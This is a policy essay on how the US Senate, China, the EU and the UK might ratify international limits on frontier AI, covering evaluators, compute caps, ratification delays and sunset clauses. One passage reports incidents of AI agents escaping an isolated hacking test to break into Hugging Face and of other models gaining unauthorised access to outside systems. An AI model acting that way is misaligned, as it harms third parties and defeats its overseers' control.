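### Who could vouch for a limit?

The chemical weapons treaty had supporters with relevant knowledge for each kind of doubt senators had. Generals reassured them about its effect on security, and the chemical industry reassured them about its cost to business. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) also includes letters of support from the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Reserve Officers Association, whose members might have had to face chemical weapons.

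The people who know most about the dangers of AI often work for the companies that build it. A general can say whether the armed forces could manage with less capable systems, but would probably have to ask a developer how close those systems were to escaping control. In 1999 senators could ask the directors of the government-owned nuclear weapons laboratories whether old warheads would stay reliable without tests. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates models. OpenAI wants it to be the government's main evaluator of frontier systems, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that OpenAI's plan reads as a list of obligations when it is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

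Outside evaluators are another possibility. Amodei gives the example of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. But evaluators depend on companies for access, and sometimes for income or their next job. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative site, alleges that the field of AI safety belongs to Amodei's associates, through shared funders, friendships and marriage. The claim that he controls the field is exaggerated, but the field is small and its members know each other well, and an opponent of a treaty would cite those connections at a hearing.

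Anthropic has proposed a partial remedy, The Decoder reports. Companies would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent them from shopping for a lenient one. The White House accord has no such system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of the top ratings proved worthless.

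Access is also a problem. According to thezvi, the evaluators that labs have invited in do not see everything an employee would, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Those evaluators are American, and Chinese inspectors would surely see less.

Employees may be the most persuasive witnesses, because they know the systems and have something to lose by speaking out. The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously presumably saw some risk in signing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation of Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon with bringing safety fears to a wide public. But employees also own shares, and those who fear AI most may be the most likely to resign or sign, so a thousand signatures don't show what the typical engineer thinks.

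### Do the leaders want to lock in their lead?

Karpf accepts that much of what Amodei says about competition is right, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race whose pace he wants to control. Economists have long distrusted such requests. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because rules can keep competitors out. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 5 percent of a company's revenue if it brings in $1 billion, but 0.1 percent if it brings in $50 billion.

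The simplest version of the charge doesn't fit Amodei's proposal, which would apply only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Among frontier companies, a freeze that began on the same day for everyone would preserve the leader's lead for as long as it lasted, while a limit set at a fixed level of capability would stop the leader first and let its rivals catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly proposed capability limits, which is evidence in their favour. That evidence would be weaker if they were the only companies able to meet the safety conditions for going further.

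Their support has also set back their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company has published a figure for the loss, and Anthropic admits that the smaller research it continued in the meantime will recover part of the delay. A short voluntary delay also hurts a leader less than it would hurt a company in third place.

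Invented numbers can again illustrate how much a senator should learn from a company's support for a proposed limit. Suppose she thinks the limit has a 60 percent chance of being worthwhile.

| What she hears | Would say this of worthwhile limits | Would say this of worthless limits | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader supports a limit that protects its lead | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| A leader supports a limit that costs it dearly | 70% | 20% | 84% |
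| A company that is behind supports it | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| A company that is behind opposes it | 70% | 95% | 53% |

On these assumptions, Zuckerberg's opposition should barely change her mind, because Meta would oppose most limits whatever their merits. His support would change it more than Amodei's would, for the same reason that hawks have an advantage. This suggests that advocates of a limit should spend less time on the companies that already agree with them. They might start by trying to persuade Nvidia, which sells chips to developers and would lose sales under a compute cap.

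But no company can vouch for China's compliance. In the earlier example of an agreement signed by Trump, the senator needed a combined chance of 60 percent that the limit was worthwhile and that China would comply. She put the chance of compliance alone at 60 percent, so even the most convincing company in the table would bring the combined chance only to 54 percent. She would still need better inspections, or assurances from intelligence officers and generals who know what China is doing.

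The companies' support could make China less willing to agree to limits. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to keep the export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with Beijing. That position may reassure American hawks who doubt his motives, but Chinese officials can cite it as evidence that the safety argument is a cover for trying to win the AI race.

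## Can approval keep pace with fast-moving capabilities?

Chemical weapons changed very little between January 1993, when the United States signed the convention banning them, and April 1997, when the Senate approved it. Senators could be fairly confident that the treaty's text still suited the weapons it banned. Frontier AI changes much faster, so a limit could be out of date before the Senate votes on it.

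A rough way to gauge the problem is to compare past approval times with the growth of AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) both put the doubling time at about four months. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

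growth = 2^(t/d)

The table also uses a slower doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) gives for the period from 2019 to 2025.

| Treaty | Signature to Senate vote | Doublings at 4 months each | Growth at that rate | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1.6 months | 0.4 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| INF | 5.6 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| New START | 8.5 months | 2.1 | 4.4 times | 2.3 times |
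| Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 months | 13 | About 7,000 times | About 160 times |

This comparison of speeds is not a forecast. If the length of tasks a system could do grew 7,000-fold from 16 hours, it could do jobs that take one person more than 50 working years, and nobody knows whether the trend could last that long.

The table also leaves out the years of negotiation before each signature and the laws that Congress had to pass afterwards. But the Senate can act quickly, as it did when it approved the Limited Test Ban within seven weeks. The chemical convention waited so long largely because its supporters weren't sure they had the votes, so the agreements most likely to be outdated by the time they are approved are those that were already in political trouble.

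### How good is the yardstick?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those human times could more than double or halve a system's horizon. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

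METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and newer systems have reached that range. Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

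METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that AI systems used inside the companies that build them succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. A senator could reasonably conclude that AI changes a good deal during a normal ratification, without trusting any particular multiple.

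### What goes out of date

A cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as developers learn to train equally capable systems with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the Senate took as long to approve a compute cap as it took to approve New START, then by the day of the vote a developer could stay under the cap and still build a system that would have needed between 2 and 18 times the permitted compute on the day of signature. The limit would be somewhat looser than the negotiators had agreed at the low end of that range, and might no longer restrain much at the high end.

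Developers can also improve a system after training, by letting it work longer on each problem or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold covers such improvements. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that computes more while running. Barnett points out that running a system this way may need a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching.

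Governments have so far used compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers must meet safety duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations in Joe Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. The Sanders–Casar bill would trigger its pause at 10^25, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford training runs above a fixed threshold. A pause that affected a handful of developers when its sponsors wrote it could therefore affect dozens by the time it passed, and some of them would lobby against it.

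Definitions in words have a similar problem. According to a summary quoted by MeriTalk (2026), the same bill covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. That could describe a distant danger or a product already on sale, depending on which humans the drafters had in mind and how broad the range must be. If ordinary products came to fit the description, some legislators would want to enforce the ban and others would want to rewrite it, which would take another act of Congress.

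The evidence senators rely on can also become outdated before they vote. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by seven months, which is shorter than the wait for approval of New START. Senators who heard at a spring hearing that the United States was ahead could vote in winter, after China had caught up.

More recent evidence may exist only inside the companies. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A Senate committee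 might get the full version in a closed session, but the public and China would not.

### Changing the terms without another vote

Treaties on other subjects have ways to update their terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls most closely in an annex, which members can change by a simplified procedure if the change is technical. After Novichok nerve agents poisoned several people in England in 2018, members added them to the list. The change took effect in June 2020, which was quick by treaty standards but more than two years after the first poisoning. An AI annex could similarly list the chips that count towards a cap or the tests that inspectors use. Senators would give up the right to approve each entry, a small sacrifice as long as the annex stays technical. They would be much less willing to put the cap itself in the annex, because the cap is the treaty's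 central term.

The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting its members tighten the limits. If they can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can adjust the schedule for gases the treaty already covers. The new schedule binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. The 1987 text would only have halved the use of CFCs in industrial countries. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned that into a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added a group of refrigerants, and the Senate approved it nearly six years later.

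A similar procedure for AI could lower a compute cap within about a year, depending on how often members met. The Senate would be consenting in advance to limits it had never seen, perhaps including some the American government opposed. Negotiators could make this easier to accept by weighting the votes. Under the original Montreal rules, the majority had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the gases, so the biggest users were hard to outvote. In a treaty between only the United States and China, both would have to agree to every change, which would protect the Senate from surprises but allow China to block a lower cap.

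American courts might not enforce every later decision by a treaty's members. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat one such decision, made under the Montreal Protocol, as law, partly because doing so would raise constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The case concerned exemptions rather than the protocol's adjustment procedure, but a careful Congress would still pass a statute that sets out how an American agency should put new limits into effect.

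Congress could also let the agency set the limits. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give the government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An agency can respond to a new model faster than Congress can, but the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise regulatory decisions of great economic importance. Legislators therefore couldn't avoid a hard vote by passing a vague law and leaving the agency to work out the extent of its powers.

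Once Congress had delegated the power to set the cap, it would struggle to take it back. The Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress can't veto an agency's decision by itself, so overturning a decision would take a new law, which needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The agency would also answer to the president, so a senator who wanted a tight cap could reasonably fear that the next administration would raise it. Congress could let the agency lower the cap on its own but require a congressional vote to raise it, though senators who worried about falling behind China would want the opposite rule.

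Finally, the president could make a political commitment with China to observe the limit from signature until the Senate voted. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests. A freeze would keep the terms from becoming outdated so quickly, but a president's promise to Beijing doesn't by itself bind private companies, which would have to cooperate voluntarily or under some existing law. Informal restraint can also end abruptly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Senators would keep their formal power to reject the treaty, but they would lose some leverage because they would be deciding whether to end a limit instead of whether to start one.

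### How should a limit end?

Legislators commit to less when an agreement has an expiry date, because governments can decide again after a set time. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specifies the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. He thinks an AI agreement needs such conditions, because a compute cap is only a proxy for danger and may stay in force after the danger has passed.

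He judges possible conditions by four standards, in descending order of importance. A condition should track whether the risks have fallen, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to check, and have worked in earlier treaties. No option does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to risk. A period without AI accidents sounds more relevant, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one on purpose, and the safety of weaker systems is weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones. A panel of experts could judge the risks more directly, but governments might disagree with its answer and would resent being bound by it.

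Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions for raising the cap after it takes effect. The cap would apply for five years, while a new organisation proposed the conditions. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it lapse. Finke borrows the two-stage design from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed to limit anything, but his limit would apply from the start.

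This could help with a hesitant senator, who might accept five years of restraint but not an indefinite limit, and who wouldn't yet have to decide what counts as safe. But she would also have to approve an agreement whose most important clause hadn't been written. If she insisted that the Senate vote on the conditions later, the delay would return. New START is a partial precedent for avoiding a second vote. The treaty allowed an extension of up to five years, and the American and Russian presidents extended it in 2021 without going back to the Senate.

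The expiry date could also weaken the agreement. A government that wanted to escape the cap would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions, whatever their purpose, and notes that a known expiry date lets everyone time their lobbying.

Five years is also a long time for a compute cap. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, threefold a year, developers could by the end of that period build a system under the cap that would have needed 243 times as much computing at the start. Progress might slow if researchers had less computing for experiments, but Finke's plan focuses on when to raise the cap and has no comparable procedure for lowering it. Barnett thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research too. That would keep the cap effective for longer,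 but it would also give university scientists a reason to oppose it.

Finke would leave out his withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined. The clause requires four months' notice, which is about how long the time horizon has recently taken to double.

### Do incidents create openings?

Congress can at least introduce bills quickly when something goes wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 23 July, two members of the House unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in response, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill would require leading companies to build a way to shut down their models and would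 let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. Sanders's office cited these cases and the attack on Hugging Face as the reason for a ban on superintelligence. Lau and colleagues report that the new House caucus on AI safety plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what caused such incidents.

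The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis opens a brief window for new policy, which benefits people who already have a proposal ready. Legislators can draft and explain a shutdown switch in days, so it suits such a window better than a verifiable agreement with China, which takes far longer to prepare. The incidents of 2026 also involved American companies, so the obvious response was to control those companies, and the attack on Hugging Face provided no evidence that China would keep a promise.

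Introducing a bill also takes little effort. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were already circulating a draft before the attack, so some of the activity would have happened anyway. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for both parties but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

Some campaigners want to slow AI development rather than make Congress act faster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a new group called Irreplaceable, which has launched an advertising campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that halting frontier development would give legislators time to write good laws. However, legislators would first have to approve the halt itself, at their usual speed.

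### Or does progress create opponents?

Barnett argues, by contrast, that restraint gets politically harder the longer governments wait. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people will notice more of what they could lose. Investors build data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and companies gain money and influence with which to oppose limits. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he has reason to favour early action. His reasoning also suits anyone who wants restrictions before there is strong evidence for them, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

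OpenAI's researchers show how quickly dependence can grow. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep their best coding agents for three months. These are unusually heavy users, and the questions were hypothetical. A compute cap also wouldn't take the agents away. Barnett recommends letting people keep using existing systems because voters would then lose only improvements they hadn't yet seen.

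Investors are harder to satisfy because they have already paid for those improvements. Anthropic sold shares to the public four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and AP reports that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market. Barnett acknowledges that AI could also turn people against it by taking their jobs or helping criminals.

Both arguments may be right over different periods. Public attention to an incident can fade within weeks, whereas a data centre or a pension fund's shares will still be there when the Senate votes. If so, a long ratification helps opponents, and supporters would have their best chance after a frightening incident that occurs before most people rely on the technology.

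### The missile crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known scare to precede an arms control treaty. Finke notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty eleven months after the crisis.

The Cuban Missile Crisis was only one cause of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. People had protested about radioactive fallout since the 1950s, and governments had been negotiating over tests since 1958. The United States and Britain proposed a limited ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union rejected it. When Khrushchev changed his mind the following summer, negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks because they already knew its rough terms.

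Despite the fear of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections the Soviets should allow to check for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. The weapons laboratories kept working, and no large industry lost its main source of growth. A comparable AI agreement might restrict the most dangerous experiments, or the release of certain models, while letting companies continue to train new ones.

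The Cuban missile crisis threatened the American and Soviet governments at once, and both had helped cause it. Chinese officials, however, could treat the attack on Hugging Face as an American company's mistake. An incident in which both the United States and China lost control of their systems would be more like the 1962 crisis, but it would help a verifiable limit pass only if negotiators had already worked out the inspections. Negotiators had not done that by 1963, and the test ban treaty that passed that year was one that needed no inspectors.

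## How would approval work in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Chinese and European leaders who sign a limit on frontier AI also have to get it accepted at home. European countries build few frontier systems, but they could still undermine a limit by staying out of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a developer capped elsewhere might look for data centres anywhere in Europe.

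### Who decides in China?

On paper, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decides whether to ratify a treaty. The committee has about 170 members and acts for the full congress between its yearly meetings. Under its treaty-making law, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), the State Council, China's cabinet, sends a signed treaty to the committee, and the president then acts on the committee's decision.

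Political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement that its parties say needs ratification must go to the Standing Committee. Many lesser agreements need only be approved by the State Council or filed with it. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore require the Standing Committee's ratification or, for some kinds of agreement, avoid it. Withdrawal follows the same procedure as joining, so on paper a Chinese president has less freedom to leave a treaty than an American president has.

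In China, the Communist Party decides on a treaty before the legislature does. Under regulations in force since January 2023, officials must report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it touches vital national interests, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). A treaty limiting frontier AI would surely qualify. The Central Committee has about 200 full members and usually meets only once a year. Between meetings, the Politburo and its smaller standing committee, both led by Xi Jinping, exercise its powers. The leadership has already accepted a treaty by the time it reaches the legislature, and there is no public record of legislators voting down a treaty that the leadership wanted.

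Ratification could still be slow. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the same day as the United States in 1996. Its government later said that it had sent the treaty to the legislature, which has never approved it. Most outside analysts think Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify first. If they are right, China could also leave a treaty limiting AI with its legislature while the US Senate debated it.

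### What Beijing says about slowing down

China's government publicly opposes slowing AI development. On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, and called instead for "open and inclusive development" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The commerce ministry also objected to the essay. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

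Chinese officials were unlikely to welcome a slowdown that came with those demands, so the reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer without them. But the suspicion goes beyond Amodei. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-backed newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who believe that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Anyone who believes this would be unimpressed if an American president moved from one camp to the other. Another *Global Times* article, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), accuses the American executives of protecting their market dominance, since their companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

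Chinese authorities acknowledge some of the same dangers. The cyberspace regulator's updated safety framework calls for monitoring whether AI could advance beyond human expectations and control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Even in its editorial against Amodei, the *Global Times* argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and critical infrastructure (Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*). In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to verify this.

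China also regulates its AI companies closely. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, they must also put it through a security assessment and register its algorithm. These rules largely exempt research and internal use, so they don't limit the size of the systems companies may train. But they show that Beijing can make companies comply without a long fight in the legislature. China has no comprehensive AI law, although the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding one up (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

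The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. That gives ministries and local governments a reason to resist any policy that appears to limit AI. But the plan is mostly about using AI, so a cap on training might not interfere with it much if existing systems stayed available. A Chinese leader could present such a cap as compatible with growth, provided it didn't seem to keep China permanently in second place.

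### Do Chinese officials, firms and experts disagree?

Some disagreement is public. In March 2024 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western scientists in Beijing to call for "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as improving itself without human approval. Mint reports that senior executives in the industry, by contrast, have generally not asked for a slowdown. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips. A company short of chips has little reason to ask for a cap on computing power unless the cap would restrict its American rivals more.

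In December 2026, according to Kanchwala, the Chinese experts Gao Wen, Gong Ke and Xue Lan rejected the American executives' calls for a slowdown and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation. They treated restrictions on specific systems as a separate matter and discussed which systems governments should restrict. At a Hong Kong forum that month, Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that the question for AI had shifted from what it can do to what it should do. Xinhua reports that he wanted clear laws and responsibilities to match.

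There is no comparable record of what China's leaders think. Vesti.bg infers that they treat control at home and competition abroad as separate matters and aren't yet willing to accept outside limits on development. Their public statements fit that reading, but they would also fit a government that would accept a limit on better terms and sees no advantage in revealing those terms. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether the generals, the security ministry and the economic planners want different things. Chinese citizens, who leaned towards national rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, have no vote on a treaty.

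### Easier to agree, harder to believe?

A government has less trouble delivering what it signs when few people or bodies at home can block its decisions. China's leaders don't need the votes of 67 senators, as a US president may to get a treaty approved. But the few people who can approve a limit can also drop it, perhaps secretly, and China has no opposition party or independent court to object. China also has less bargaining power from the threat of rejection at home. Jimmy Carter could warn Panama that the Senate might reject a treaty, but few foreigners would believe a Chinese negotiator who said the same of the Standing Committee.

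*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a doctoral dissertation, studies how a democracy decides whether to believe an autocracy by examining nine occasions on which the Soviet Union tried to reassure the United States that its intentions were defensive. A common theory holds that a government can prove its sincerity by accepting a loss that a deceiver would refuse. Bowen thinks it matters who bears the loss, because an autocrat can shift the harm from a failed gesture onto the population. Bowen therefore argues that American officials looked for signs that Soviet leaders had put their own positions at risk, for instance by defying the army, the security services or hardliners in the Party.

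| Soviet signal | Kind of signal | Did US officials believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament proposal, May 1955 | Arms control | No |
| Austrian State Treaty, 1955 | Easing tension | No |
| Troop cut, 1956 | Troop cut | No |
| Troop cut, 1960 | Troop cut | Yes |
| SALT I | Arms control | Yes |
| Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | Easing tension | No |
| Helsinki Accords, 1975 | Easing tension | Yes |
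| SALT II | Arms control | Yes |
| Troop cut, 1988 | Troop cut | Yes |

In the negotiations over the Helsinki Accords, Leonid Brezhnev wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and Western European governments demanded freer movement of people and information in return. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, cared so little about the text that he said they could write it "in Swahili". Although the KGB feared that the Western demands would cause unrest in the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders had accepted nearly all of them by May 1975. Bowen finds that this convinced Kissinger they were sincere. Kissinger also hoped to use the talks as leverage for SALT II, which gave him another reason to start paying attention.

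Suppose an American official thinks it equally likely that a Chinese leader means to keep a limit or to cheat. If no one at home would object to signing, a sincere leader might sign 95 percent of the time and an insincere one 85 percent, so a signature would raise the official's estimate of sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. If signing would anger the army, perhaps 60 percent of sincere leaders and 10 percent of insincere ones would still sign, and a signature would raise the estimate to 86 percent.

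A leader can also take too much risk. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in 1988, American officials believed he meant it but worried that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse the policy. The theory also doesn't fit every case. Bowen says that Soviet leaders took political risks for the Basic Principles Agreement, a set of rules for superpower conduct, but the Nixon administration almost ignored it.

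The pattern has other possible explanations. American officials disbelieved all three signals from 1955 and 1956 and believed five of the six that came later. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state who had dismissed many Soviet overtures as signs of weakness, died in 1959. Bowen also finds that officials' existing views of Moscow sometimes led them to ignore a signal. In his judgement all nine signals were genuine, so an official who believed every Soviet signal would have been right each time, and the study can't show whether political risk at home helps to tell genuine signals from false ones.

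The nearest equivalent for a limit on AI might be a Chinese leader letting foreign inspectors into data centres over the objections of the army and the security ministry. But Americans would have to know about the objections, and China's leaders try to hide such disputes. Xi has also removed several of his most senior generals since 2023. If generals can't threaten him, he risks little by overruling them, and the gesture would prove less than the same one from Brezhnev. American officials would then depend more on what the inspectors found. Convincing officials may not be enough in any case, since SALT II was among the signals they believed and Carter still couldn't get the treaty through the Senate.

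### The European Union

The EU can join treaties in its own right. The national governments, meeting in the Council, authorise talks and later decide whether to sign and conclude the treaty. For most subjects they need a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Some subjects, including much of foreign policy, require unanimity. An agreement also needs the European Parliament's consent if it covers a field where Parliament shares the power to make ordinary EU law, as it does for the regulation of AI products.

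The European Parliament can refuse consent to a treaty. In 2012 it rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39 after protests across Europe, although the EU and 22 member states had already signed it. MEPs have favoured strict limits on weapons that use AI, voting 566 to 47 in 2018 for a resolution that urged governments to negotiate a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

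If a treaty also covers matters that belong to the member states, it is usually called a mixed agreement, and each state has to ratify it under its own constitution. A treaty confined to commercial AI might avoid national ratification, because the EU already has common rules in the AI Act. But national security remains each country's responsibility, and the AI Act exempts military systems. A treaty that limited military as well as commercial AI would very probably need approval from national parliaments, and in Belgium from regional ones too.

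The trade agreement between the EU and Canada shows how one regional parliament can delay an EU agreement. Leaders planned to sign it on 27 October 2016, but Belgium's government could not sign without the consent of its regions. Two weeks earlier, the parliament of Wallonia, which represents about 3.6 million people in a union of roughly 510 million, had voted against it. The Walloons objected in particular to special tribunals for foreign investors. They consented after receiving written assurances and a promise that Belgium would ask the EU's highest court whether the tribunals were legal. The EU and Canada signed on 30 October, and the court upheld the tribunals in 2019.

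The signing was only three days late, and Wallonia won no change to the main text. Eight years later, ten countries had still not ratified the agreement. But most of it has applied since September 2017, because EU law allows provisional application once the Council agrees. Negotiators could use the same method to apply a limit on AI before every country ratifies it, though probably only the parts within the EU's powers. They could also put the military provisions in a separate treaty, much as the EU has since separated investor tribunals from trade deals.

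European governments have become less willing to restrict AI since they passed the AI Act in 2024. The act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, were mostly due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were late, while critics saw the delay as a concession to industry. Both explanations are probably partly right.

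The postponed duties concern how organisations use AI, so the delay is weaker evidence about frontier AI regulation than it seems. Separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025. They include assessing and reducing serious risks, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images made without consent. European legislators seem readier to ban a particular harm than to accept slower growth across the economy, and many of them would expect a compute cap to slow growth. A cap might still be easier to pass than the postponed duties were to enforce, since very few of the companies it would restrict are European.

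### The United Kingdom

British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, and Parliament has only limited power to stop them. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must put a signed treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days, which often takes five or six weeks, or longer if there is a recess. If neither House votes against it, ministers may ratify. If the House of Commons objects, ministers can explain why they still want to ratify, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then object again, and in principle it can block a treaty indefinitely this way. The House of Lords can only require ministers to explain why they want to ratify.

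The Commons has never used this power. The act doesn't guarantee a vote, and the government controls most of the timetable. In January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 against ratifying a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda until the government had put safeguards in place. The government ratified it three months later. A British prime minister with a secure majority therefore faces almost as few obstacles to a treaty as a Chinese leader does. Open debate and a free press make British intentions easier to judge, so a government can be credible even when few institutions can block its decisions.

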